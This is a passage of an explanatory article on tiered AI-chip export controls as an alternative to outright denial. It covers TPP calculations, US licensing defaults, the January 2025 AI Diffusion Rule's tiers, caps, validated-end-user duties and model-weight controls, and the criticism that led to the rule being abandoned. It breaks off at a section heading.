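# Tiered access to AI chips as an alternative to outright denial

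## Chips, export licenses and the choice between denial and limited access

Tiered access to AI chips is a form of export control in which a government gives other countries limited access to advanced processors, on terms that vary by country. AI chips are processors built to train or run artificial intelligence models, and Nvidia's H100 data center chip is the best known. Since October 2022 the United States has pursued outright denial toward China, trying to keep the most capable chips out of the country. Limited access covers everything between denial and free sale: a quota, a slower chip, remote use of chips in a data center elsewhere, or paid use of a finished model. The broadest attempt at it, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, sorted the world's countries into three tiers. The government disowned the rule in May 2025 and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

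### Why governments control chips

An AI system needs data, algorithms and compute, the processing capacity used to train or run it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is the easiest of these inputs for a government to govern. Data, algorithms and trained models are information, which people can easily copy and share. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can withhold them from a particular buyer. They are also countable, and a large training run is hard to hide because it often takes thousands of chips in one data center that draws heavily on the power grid.

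A few companies dominate each stage of the AI chip supply chain. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, using extreme ultraviolet lithography machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML, to print the finest circuits. A government that can influence any of these firms can influence the finished chips.

Sastry and colleagues also list the ways such control can fail. Buyers can smuggle chips, some dangerous narrow models need little compute, and a country under pressure can "decouple" by building a supply chain beyond the controller's reach. Algorithms also improve. Egan's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, cites research that the compute needed to train a model of given ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a country with a fixed stock of chips could, after two years,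 train a model that would have needed eight times the stock at the start. The most advanced models would also have improved by then, so the gain goes mostly to followers, but any fixed ceiling on chips still becomes less restrictive over time.

### How a license works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces American export controls. It assigns a code to each type of good it controls. Compute Law Blog, a guide for compliance officers, gives the main codes for AI chips as 3A090, for the chips themselves, and 4A090, for computers that contain them. Before shipping a listed chip, a company must check whether the destination or the buyer triggers a license requirement and, if so, apply to BIS. The requirement can also apply after the first sale, when an owner sends the chip to another country or transfers it to someone else in the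 same country.

An applicant for an AI-chip export license must attach a purchase order and state the chips' combined processing performance, according to the federal regulations as CustomsMobile reproduced them in August 2026. If BIS approves the application, it generally limits the license to the quantity on the order. BIS can therefore add up what it has licensed, which makes a quota for a country administratively feasible.

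Access to controlled chips depends heavily on the default that licensing officers apply. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse a license unless the applicant shows good reason for an exception. Under a presumption of approval, they grant it unless something in the application counts against doing so, while case-by-case review has no default. The Bureau of Industry and Security can change a country's access a great deal by changing the default, without changing the list of controlled chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

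The foreign direct product rule lets the United States control where a chip made in Taiwan can be sent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *AI Diffusion Rule* applied US export law to an AI chip made abroad if the chip was the "direct product" of specified technology or software itself subject to that law, or if it came from a plant whose essential equipment was such a product. Advanced chip factories depend on American design software and tools, so the foreign direct product rule covers nearly all leading AI chips made outside China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept the worldwide reach of this provision when it rescinded the Diffusion Rule. Without that reach, denial by one government would mostly shift orders to factories in other countries, whereas now a denied country's main remaining supplier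 is China's own industry.

### Total processing performance

To compare chips and add them up, the regulations use a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can perform per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and these operations make up most of a neural network's computation. By convention, a multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so the formula multiplies by bit length to correct for this. A chip that performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score.

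For the H100 the sum is short. Its published speed for 16-bit numbers is 989.5 trillion operations per second, with each multiply-accumulate already counted as two, so

989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

3DTested's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* gives both figures for the H200, a later Nvidia chip. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* notes that the H100 has the same processing performance, so the figures apply to it too.

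One H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so dividing a limit written in TPP by that number converts it into H100s. In November 2026, for example, BIS set a threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s, for data centers that rent capacity to Chinese companies. TechCrunch rounds this to about 750, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats that figure.

TPP, however, measures peak calculating speed and leaves out memory. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, describes the H200 as essentially an H100 with more memory. The extra memory is valuable for many uses, yet a quota in TPP would count the two chips as equal. BIS seems to have recognized this problem, since its January 2026 change required a TPP below 21,000 and also limited memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move in and out of a chip's memory (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

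### Denial: the controls of 2022 and 2023

BIS issued the first broad controls on AI chips on October 7, 2022. They created the control codes for advanced chips and computers containing them, restricted exports for Chinese supercomputers, and restricted the equipment and American expertise that Chinese firms could use to make advanced chips at home. BIS justified the controls on military grounds, saying that advanced chips, and the AI models trained on them, could help China design weapons of mass destruction and other advanced weapons and build surveillance systems.

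A year later BIS revised the package. Its rule on chips (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) simplified the technical thresholds and set a presumption of denial for Macau and every country in Country Group D:5, the US list of countries under an arms embargo. TechCrunch counts 22 members, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rules name Macau separately because it is not on the list, while Hong Kong counts as part of China.

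The 2023 rule also added a headquarters test. The presumption of denial applies to a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever it takes delivery. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Germany faces the same default as its parent in Shenzhen. BIS meant the test to stop companies from getting around the controls by buying through foreign subsidiaries.

For a further group of countries outside D:5, BIS required a license but presumed approval. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), about 40 destinations needed a license before November 2026. The 2023 controls therefore already treated countries in three ways: denial for China and the other embargoed states, licensing with presumed approval for some others, and no license requirement for most of the world. They set no ceiling on quantity for countries outside the embargo.

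The denial was never complete, even for China. The 2023 rule created an exception, Notified Advanced Computing, that let sellers ship some less powerful chips after notifying BIS, and chips below the thresholds needed no such license. "Outright denial" is still a fair name for the policy, since it aimed to stop Chinese companies from getting any of the best chips. BIS also restricted chipmaking equipment, because a ban on chip purchases alone would have left China free to buy the machines and make its own chips.

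### Four layers of access

A government that wants to limit access rather than deny it can set tiers at four points, which differ mainly in how much the supplier can take back later.

Chips are the most familiar form of limited access. The government can limit how many a country gets, how fast they are, where they can be installed and who may run them. Once delivered, the chips will work for years, and the supplier can influence the owner only through spare parts, software updates, inspections and the threat of refusing the next order. The typical risk is diversion, in which chips go to a buyer or use that the license does not allow.

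Customers who rent compute use chips in a data center that somebody else runs. They send in their programs and data, receive the results, and lose access when the operator closes the account. For years American law hardly covered this arrangement. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), from the law firm WilmerHale, quotes earlier BIS guidance that selling computing capacity fell outside the export regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies that could not buy the chips could apparently rent them in Southeast Asia, and data centers there grew to serve them.

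The third layer is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who holds them can run the model, adjust it and pass it on without involving the developer. Weights are therefore the hardest layer to give limited access to, because a copied file cannot be taken back. In the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) placed export controls on model weights for the first time, covering certain advanced closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights). BIS removed that control in November 2026.

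Selling only the use of a model gives away the least. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers and sells answers through an application programming interface (API), so it can monitor what customers ask, refuse some requests and close accounts. Customers can still collect a model's answers and train a cheaper model on them, a technique called distillation. Egan reports a widespread belief that the Chinese company DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how for its R1 model, perhaps in this way.

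These layers can partly substitute for one another. Egan recommends that the United States support access to useful AI applications abroad, partly because this would reduce other countries' demand for their own top-end computing facilities. A hospital system that wants a good diagnostic model may not care who owns the chips, but a defense ministry probably does, and will be reluctant to depend on a service that a foreign government can switch off.

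### What denial does to a rival

If one country refuses to sell AI chips to another, the other has less computing power, which should slow its AI development. The refusal also gives it a reason to make its own chips and to hurry. The choice between denial and limited access depends on which effect is larger, and on whether a limited supply would keep most of the slowdown while avoiding much of the push to make chips domestically.

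There is good evidence that denial hurts. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, quoted by Egan, said that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." The worry about substitutes is as old as the controls. In the public comments on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress relayed a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security answered that it shared the concern about unilateral controls and meant to keep them narrow. It also defended acting quickly, saying that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts.

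Egan argues that too much reliance on restriction alienates allies and encourages rival supply chains, and she cites China's state chip fund of close to $100 billion. The fund is weaker evidence than it looks, because Beijing set it up in 2014, eight years before the first broad chip controls, when China already wanted its own chip industry. Its size does not show how much harder China has tried since 2022. The Institute for Progress expects exports of H100s and H200s to add to China's total compute and do little to slow its move to domestic chips, contrary to those who hope that sales will weaken the Chinese effort.

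Part of the disagreement comes from the word "race", which people use for at least three activities. One is building a domestic chip industry, with factories, equipment makers and customers who will accept worse products for a while. Denying a country foreign chips helps its industry by leaving buyers with no other supplier, while partial sales take some of those buyers away. Controls on chipmaking equipment hinder the industry by making factories harder to build, even when there are plenty of customers.

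Limited access may, however, speed up AI development, because that requires compute now, from any source. A shipment of Nvidia chips that reduces demand for Chinese processors also gives Chinese laboratories more capacity to train models. A policy can therefore slow the chip race while speeding up the AI race, so anyone who reports that it "reduced racing" needs to specify which race.

Cutting safety work is the activity that most worries people who study AI risk, and the one that chip controls affect least directly. A developer cuts it by testing a model for less time before release, or by postponing research on how to control the model, because it believes a competitor will otherwise arrive first. Whether denial makes this more likely depends on how the two sides see the gap between them. A leader with a secure margin can take more time, though it may not choose to. A follower under denial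 may conclude that it cannot catch up, or that it has to take every available shortcut, and formal models of racing produce different results depending on their assumptions about this. The incentive to race, broadly what a state expects to gain by hurrying even if safety suffers, covers all three activities, but a quota on chips can increase some of them and reduce others.

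## The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule: tiers, caps and exceptions

BIS announced the AI Diffusion Rule on January 13, 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office. The rule required a license for sales to every country, then exempted the buyers and quantities that worried officials least. It also restricted rented compute for the largest training runs and controlled model weights, but did not restrict API access. Companies had until May 15 to comply, but never had to because BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

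### The drafters' aims

The rule's official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), argues that any export of advanced chips or models raises the risk that somebody steals them or passes them on to a barred country. Some risk remains even when the buyer is a vetted company in an allied country with a good export-control system. BIS cited public reports that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips. With a worldwide license requirement, officials would at least know where the chips were going.

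The drafters did not want a worldwide ban, however, because they thought people in other countries would miss much of the benefit of AI unless trustworthy foreign companies could buy chips in large numbers. American developers also had an interest in selling abroad, and to serve foreign customers well they might need to build large data centers in other countries and keep copies of their models there.

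The drafters also wanted the largest clusters and the most advanced weights to spread in stages, so that officials and developers would have time to study the risks of each generation of models and work on safeguards before the technology was everywhere. This part of the rule is the most closely related to the worry about racing. It assumes that a delay abroad is useful for safety at home, but BIS did not require American developers to use the delay for safety work, and a company could have used it to work on its next model instead.

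### A license for every destination

The license requirement covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and somewhat slower chips with high performance for their area. The H100's TPP is 15,832, more than three times that threshold. BIS also widened the foreign direct product rule to match, to cover foreign-made chips bound for any country.

The rule made two exceptions for ordinary trade. Sellers could ship less sensitive chips, those neither designed nor marketed for data centers, to any country outside the embargo. Private companies could also, without a license, receive AI chips to develop, manufacture or store them. Chips pass through factories and warehouses in many countries before they reach a customer, and BIS said it wanted to limit disruption to supply chains. A factory could not use the chips to train a model, and sellers had to record how many went in and came out.

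### The first tier

BIS listed the countries it trusted most: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its two criteria were that the government had measures against diversion in place and that the country had an "ecosystem" in which firms would use advanced AI in ways that served the security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its partners. The second leaves a lot of room for judgment. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members made the list, and Poland, a NATO ally, did not.

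A company based in a first-tier country and taking delivery in one could buy chips without a license or a cap. It had to sign one certificate, which is reproduced in AGORA's archived copy of the operative text, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). The buyer promised not to pass the chips to a company from outside the first tier, or rent them to such a company for training a model above the weights threshold. Sellers had to send BIS the certificate only for buyers whose total reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

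Eligibility for the first-tier exception depended on both a company's home country and the place of delivery. A Polish company building a data center in Germany could not use the exception and had to apply for a license, although BIS would presume approval because the site was in Germany.

### The barred countries

BIS kept the presumption of denial and the headquarters test of 2023 for Macau and the embargoed countries, making only procedural changes. Exporters using the Notified Advanced Computing exception now had to report a chip's memory bandwidth and the size of any cluster it would join. BIS expected this information to speed up its reviews.

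The Diffusion Rule is therefore poor evidence on whether limited access calms a rival, because BIS offered graded access only to middle-tier countries, most of which were not racing the United States.

### The middle tier

All other countries, including India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland and Iceland, were in the middle tier. Buyers there could get chips in several ways, depending on the size of the order.

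Small orders needed no license. Any one buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s. BIS described quantities of this size as well below what a developer needs to train the most advanced models. The numbers support that. A model at the rule's weights threshold takes 10^26 operations to train, and 1,700 H100s running without a pause at their published 16-bit speed would need

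10^26 ÷ (1,700 × 989.5 × 10^12) ≈ 59 million seconds,

which is about 22 months. Real training runs fall well short of a chip's published speed, so the true figure would be longer still.

The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a buyer could not exceed it by ordering through subsidiaries. But no matching limit applied to a whole country. Thirty unrelated companies that each bought the maximum would together have received slightly more in one year than BIS meant to license to their country in three years.

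That larger figure was the country allocation. For the years 2025 to 2027, BIS would presume approval of license applications until the total for a country reached 790 million TPP:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s.

The ceiling covered the whole period, so a country that used it up in 2025 would get nothing more under it in 2026. It was the same for every middle-tier country, whether India or Iceland. Chips delivered before 2025 did not count. The ceiling applied to installed chips, so a chip stopped counting if it failed or its owner sold it.

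Once a country reached its allocation, BIS would review further applications under a "policy of denial". This wording is stricter than the presumption of denial that applied to China, which an applicant could try to overcome. But BIS also described its approach to very large quantities as a presumption of denial, so it may not have meant to treat a Polish buyer over the limit more harshly than a Chinese one.

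A government could raise its country's ceiling by up to 100 percent, to 1.58 billion TPP or about 99,800 H100s, by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips in line with American security interests. BIS did not specify in the rule what these assurances had to contain. It created a separate list for countries that had given them, but had named none when it published the rule. License applicants could also prompt the process by giving BIS the names of officials in their own government to contact.

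Each application needed a purchase order, which made it harder for a company to reserve part of its country's quota just to keep competitors out. Licenses ran for one year instead of the usual four. The Bureau of Industry and Security also promised a public running total for each country, and by February 10, 2025, it had posted a dashboard comparing allocations with the amounts it had licensed, as its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* shows.

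### Validated end users

The country allocation was too small for a large cloud company, and BIS did not intend such companies to depend on it. They could instead apply to become validated end users, which BIS cleared in advance to receive chips for their data centers if they met set security conditions. BIS had opened this status to data centers in October 2024, and the Diffusion Rule divided it into a universal and a national form. For either form, the owner of the chips applied, and a separate company that operated them needed its own authorization. Chips delivered to a validated end user did not count against the country allocation.

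Universal status was for companies based in the first tier. A company needed only one authorization to build data centers anywhere outside the barred countries, and BIS committed to deciding complete applications within 30 days. Once authorized, the company had to notify BIS 180 days before the first chips went to a new site.

In exchange, the company accepted limits on where it put its computing power, set in Supplement No. 10 to part 748 of the export regulations as shares of the total TPP that it and its affiliates owned. No more than 25 percent could be outside the first tier, and no more than 7 percent in any single country outside it. Companies based in the United States also had to keep at least half there. An American company with the equivalent of one million H100s could therefore place up to 500,000 abroad, of which at most 250,000 could be in the middle tier and at most 70,000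 in a single middle-tier country such as India. It would have needed at least four middle-tier countries to use its full 25 percent. Because the limits were shares, the permitted numbers grew whenever the company bought more chips for any location.

National status was open to companies from any country outside the embargo, including first-tier companies that preferred it. It covered one country at a time, so a company that wanted data centers in Brazil and India needed two authorizations. Each company's ceiling in each country was a set quantity that rose every quarter. BIS set these ceilings in § 748.15, the section of the regulations on validated end users. The H100 figures are the official ceilings divided by 15,832.

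| Period | Ceiling per company and country (million TPP) | Approximate H100s |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 | 119,900 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 | 169,900 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 | 219,900 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 | 269,900 |
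| 2027, all year | 5,064 | 319,900 |

These are running totals, so a company that had 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025 could add about 19,900 the next quarter. By 2027 one company's allocation could be more than six times that of the country it was in, and several companies could hold national status in the same country.

BIS said it estimated the size of the cluster needed to train the most advanced models, projected its growth over three years, and set each ceiling about 12 months, or one generation of models, behind that projection. The ceiling for the start of 2026 therefore implies that BIS thought a leading developer needed about 120,000 H100s at the start of 2025, and the ceiling for 2027 implies that one would need about 320,000 by the start of 2026.

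A quota that keeps a country one year behind the leader still lets it grow as fast as the leader. Whether a country would accept this depends on what it wants from AI. A government that wanted better hospitals or tax offices would lose little by being a year late, but one that wanted the leading AI company to be its own would object to the limit, however fast it rose.

### What validated companies had to do

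Supplement No. 10 also contains the security duties, and they are long. Among the main ones, as AGORA reproduces them:

- The data center had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest standard that the US government applies to cloud services for its unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year.
- The company had to guard the site around the clock, or install an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time, and build the server rooms without windows. It also needed procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips.
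- It had to vet everyone with unescorted access, and exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a barred country.
- Twice a year it had to report to BIS how many controlled chips it had and where. BIS could inspect its records on site.
- Chips needed a documented chain of custody in transit, and the company had to report theft, loss or tampering within 30 days.

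National applicants also had to list their current and potential customers and show how they would prove that chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring the time a signal takes to travel between the chips and a nearby secure server, because a long delay would suggest that the chips were somewhere else.

The rules for model weights were stricter still. A company had to keep controlled weights on devices that no other organization used, and limit how fast data could leave through every connection to those devices. If someone could extract the weights through a connection in six months or less, the company had to restrict it to a narrow interface, such as one that only answers queries. Extracting one terabyte of weights in six months takes about 63 kilobytes per second, so for a model of that size the requirement would cover nearly any useful connection.

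Other conditions concerned a company's relations with China. A validated company could have no ties to the military or intelligence bodies of the barred countries. It also had to show it had eliminated "supply chain dependencies" on advanced AI chips and certain networking equipment from companies based in those countries, and to report joint ventures with them. A cloud company in Malaysia, for instance, could not have relied on a mixture of Nvidia and Huawei chips. Washington made access to American hardware conditional on giving up the main alternative, which mattered a good deal to middle-tier governments that preferred not to choose between the two.

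Heim (2025) asked whether export controls can create "a U.S.-Led Global Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem" in the subtitle of *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a RAND paper published a day after the rule's release. The validation rules suggest how this could happen. In early 2025, an American cloud company with a million H100s could put 70,000 in Poland, while a Polish company with national status could have about 40,000. The American company also needed only one authorization for the whole middle tier. A middle-tier country that wanted large amounts of compute quickly therefore had good reason to invite an American provider, which would own the chips and answer to BIS.

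The arrangement worked only as long as middle-tier countries had no better source of chips. BIS could revoke a company's status if the company broke the conditions or if either government ended its agreement with the other. Revocation would stop new chips but would not remove those already installed. The threat would be serious for a growing company with few other suppliers, and much less so for one that could buy what it needed from China.

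### The control on model weights

The new control on model weights, listed under the code 4E091, covered closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. BIS used training compute as a proxy for ability, reasoning that more computation generally produces a better model, and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. It argued that a control on models below 10^26 would have had no effect, because such models were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones.

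BIS applied a presumption of denial to exports of controlled model weights to any company based outside the first tier, because even a single leak, for example to a terrorist group, would be irreversible. Companies based in the first tier could keep controlled weights in any country not under embargo if the facility met the security standards for computers, networks and staff. An American developer could therefore run its best model from a data center in Brazil and sell access to Brazilian customers, who would never hold the weights.

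A second foreign direct product rule extended the control to the weights of models made abroad if they were trained past the threshold on chips subject to American export controls.

The rule exempted published weights altogether. BIS gave practical reasons: small companies and independent researchers depend on open models, including for work on safety, and at the time it knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It then had to decide what to do when open models improved. There would be little sense in controlling a closed model weaker than one that anybody could download, so BIS let the threshold rise:

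threshold = the larger of 10^26 and C

Here C is the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one, as measured by widely used benchmarks. If someone released a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the control would start at that level, and a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer need a license.

The rule did not control closed models that were less capable than the best open-weight model, whichever country that model came from. A Chinese laboratory could therefore have loosened an American export control by releasing the best open-weight model. Officials accepted this because nobody has a reason to steal a closed model that is worse than a free one.

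Another problem is that the test compares amounts of computation, but what matters is what the models can do. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted that closed developers have private methods that produce more capable models from the same computation. Such a developer could stay under the threshold with a model better than any published one. The phrase "needed to train" does not resolve this, because the amount of computation needed depends on whose methods one assumes.

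Developers could determine for themselves whether a model exceeded the rule's threshold, using BIS guidance or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. *The Parting Blow*, a guide to the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, notes that those who found the comparison too difficult could ask BIS for a ruling.

Developers could also train a published model further, within a limit, without bringing it under the control. The official explanation gives the limit as 2 × 10^25 additional operations or 25 percent of C, whichever is higher. The National Law Review gives the first figure as 2.5 × 10^25.

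### One buyer, three orders

To see how the routes fit together, suppose a cloud provider based in Warsaw, with no Chinese owners or partners, wants H100s for a data center in Poland. Poland is in the middle tier and has given Washington no assurances.

An order of 1,500 chips comes to 23.7 million TPP, which is under the small-order limit of 26.9 million, so the company needs no license. It signs a certificate that it has not already reached the limit that year, and the seller sends BIS a copy within 30 days of shipping. The seller must also notify BIS in advance because the shipment is over 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. The company has to buy directly from an exporter because a local distributor could not use the exception. It can buy another 199 chips this way that year, and the limit resets in January. BIS counted only licensed chips toward the country allocation, so on that wording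 the purchase does not reduce Poland's quota. The company does not have to meet any of the requirements in Supplement No. 10.

An order of 40,000 H100s totals 633.3 million TPP, more than 20 times the small-order limit but within Poland's country allocation. The obvious route is an ordinary license. The company provides a purchase order and the combined TPP, and BIS presumes approval if enough of Poland's allocation remains. The order would use 80 percent of the allocation, leaving about 9,900 H100s for every other Polish buyer until the end of 2027. If a competitor has already bought 15,000, BIS will refuse the full order, and the company will have to buy fewer chips, ask the Polish government to negotiate a higher ceiling, or seek validation.

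The ceiling for national status in the first quarter of 2025 is 39,982 H100s, so the order is 18 chips too large. It would fit from April, when the ceiling rises to 60,000. The company can either get a quick license or pay to rebuild its data center and vet its staff to American standards, as national status requires. The license is better if the company never expects to own more than 40,000 chips. A company that plans to grow should apply for national status early, and the Polish government would probably encourage it to, since its purchases would then no longer count against the national quota.

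An order of 150,000 chips is 2.37 billion TPP, three times the country allocation. Assurances from the Polish government would double the allocation to only 1.58 billion, so the buyer would need validation. As a Polish company, it cannot have universal status. It must apply for national status, accept the full list of duties and open its records to American officials. It may also need an agreement between the two governments, because Supplement No. 10 requires one, although § 748.15 provides only that the US government may seek one.

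Even then the chips would arrive in stages. The company could have about 80,000 by the end of September 2025 and 119,900 by the end of March 2026, and the ceiling would not reach 150,000 until the second quarter of 2026. It could get them all sooner by splitting the order between Poland and, for example, Portugal, because the ceiling would allow 75,000 in each country from July 2025. That would require a second authorization and possibly a second agreement.

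The alternative is to rent from a first-tier provider with universal status. Such a provider could build the data center in Poland, but under the 7 percent limit it would need to own the equivalent of at least 2.14 million H100s worldwide to put 150,000 of them there.

With either arrangement, the Warsaw company would have enough hardware to train models it was not free to train. Running at full published speed, 150,000 H100s perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for controlled weights, in a little under eight days. A validated company needed separate permission from BIS to train a model above that threshold outside the first tier, or for a customer from outside it. It could run other developers' models, sell computing time for that purpose, and train models below the threshold. It could also adjust a controlled model using up to 25 percent of the original training operations, but the presumption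 of denial made it unlikely to be given one.

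## Why the Diffusion Rule was abandoned

BIS issued the Diffusion Rule as an interim rule, with a 120-day comment period that ended the day companies had to start complying. Chip sellers, cloud companies and think tanks attacked it, and a smaller group defended it. Everything they said about its effects was a forecast, because the government dropped the rule two days before that deadline and BIS never refused anyone a chip under the caps. The companies also had money at stake. Among the critics, Nvidia sells the chips, and Oracle and Microsoft rent them out. Anthropic, which develops closed AI models, defended the rule. *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025), a paper for the research firm Rhodium Group, points out that such developers gain when challengers abroad have less compute.

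### Scarcity and the ratios

Brookings, in *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025), warned that the rule would create an artificial scarcity of American chips in about 150 countries and leave a few American companies in control of the supply. It expected prices to rise and the approved companies to press regulators to protect their position. It also objected that the limits would hold back computing in general, because advanced chips have many uses besides AI, such as graphics and the analysis of large data sets.

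Some of the criticism concerned limits on universal validated end users, which could place no more than 25 percent of their compute in the middle tier as a whole and no more than 7 percent in any one of its countries. In *America Last?*, Glueck (2025), an executive vice president at Oracle, divided 25 by 7 and concluded that about 140 countries had shrunk to three and a half. His figure holds only if a provider places the full 7 percent in every country it enters, and it could instead place 1 percent in each of 25 countries. But a provider with a limited allowance will probably use it where demand is largest, as Brookings expected, so the limits threatened small countries more than India or Brazil.

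Glueck had a better objection to measuring the limits as shares. A provider that bought more chips for customers in Ohio could then place more in India, even though nothing in India had changed. If the danger depends on how many chips a country has, its limit should not depend on how many American customers a provider serves. The ratios make more sense as a way to keep most compute, and therefore the training of the largest models, in the United States and allied countries. Goujon and colleagues infer that this was one of the rule's aims.

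He also claimed that no data center abroad could meet FedRAMP High, the security standard for validated companies, because one of its controls requires a site under US jurisdiction. If he was right, BIS would have had to waive that control before anyone could use universal status outside American territory.

Defenders of the ratios answered that the ratios only reflected where AI data center capacity already was. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas 2025), a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, cites figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis that put over half of the world's AI data center capacity in the United States and more than three quarters in the first tier. On this view, the limits would take no capacity away from anyone and would only steer new construction.

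Harithas thought this badly understated the effect on countries with large plans. Malaysia had 100 megawatts of data center capacity in 2023, and SemiAnalysis projected about 3,500 by 2027, which would have made it the third-largest data center country, after the United States and China. Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion there, probably more than the 7 percent limit would allow, and Harithas attributes Glueck's series of hostile posts to this. But Malaysia also shows why BIS was worried, since Harithas expected ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to be leasing 628 of the projected megawatts by 2027.

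India came second on his list of losers. The industrialist Mukesh Ambani had announced a 3-gigawatt campus at Jamnagar, to run on Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation after the H100. Anthropic gives the power draw of one Blackwell product, the GB200, as 1,200 watts. If half the campus's power went to cooling and other equipment, the rest would run

1,500,000,000 ÷ 1,200 = 1.25 million chips.

India's total country allocation was about 22,000 Blackwell B200 chips. National validated status would have given Ambani's company up to about 140,000 by 2027, or roughly a ninth of what its site could power. The caps might have blocked much less in practice, because announced campuses often shrink or never open, but a government that wanted such a project still had good reason to object before any chips arrived.

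Some middle-tier buyers stood to gain from the Diffusion Rule because it let them place small orders without a license. In parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, every purchase of controlled chips had needed one since 2023. Harithas therefore expected the United Arab Emirates to welcome the clearer rules. Goujon and colleagues thought the caps were aimed mainly at the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, because both had announced ambitious plans to train frontier models. These views are compatible, since a country can prefer a known quota to slow case-by-case licensing and still find the quota too small.

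### Allies in the middle tier

The Diffusion Rule divided the European Union's single market, in which a company from one member state can sell and invest in the others on equal terms. It put Germany and France in the first tier and Austria, Poland and the Baltic states in the middle one. Goujon and colleagues counted this division among the parts of the rule that the Trump administration was likely to change.

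The list also gave offense. Glueck complained that it put Israel in the same category as Yemen. He said a leaked draft had named 20 trusted countries, and that Switzerland and Poland had disappeared from it within two weeks without explanation. Harithas wrote that Poland and the Baltic states would feel slighted, "and bitterly so", after their strong support for American security policy since Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

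He also offered the best explanation of the list, that BIS seems to have unofficially screened for partners whose export controls and enforcement closely matched its own. American officials had marked some close partners in Eastern Europe and Southeast Asia as diversion risks. India's history of nonalignment and Switzerland's neutrality may have counted against them too. This would explain most of the choices, but it would not have satisfied a government willing to improve its controls. Goujon and colleagues note that BIS created no route from the middle tier to the first, and that the most a country could get by adopting American-style controls was a doubled allocation.

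Even supporters of the rule wanted its tiers changed. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) suggested letting countries with strong data center security move between tiers or obtain more chips through government agreements. Harithas proposed an intermediate tier with larger allocations and faster approvals. He argued that telling a country it may not try to win the AI race is different from telling it that it was never going to win.

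Poland's complaint reached Washington partly through Microsoft. In February 2025 the company's president, Brad Smith, went to Warsaw to announce a $700 million expansion of its data centers with the prime minister, Donald Tusk. Smith wrote in Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* that leaders of partners like Poland were asking why they had been "relegated to Tier Two status". Microsoft wanted the caps lifted, so its account is not neutral, but it fits what Harithas expected in Warsaw.

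Harithas predicted that most middle-tier governments, especially India and the Gulf states, would accept the rule in public and resent it in private. If so, their official statements are a poor measure of their opinions. Governments hoping for a higher allocation had reason to be polite to Washington, and those that wanted to bargain had reason to hint that they could buy from China.

### Caps that age

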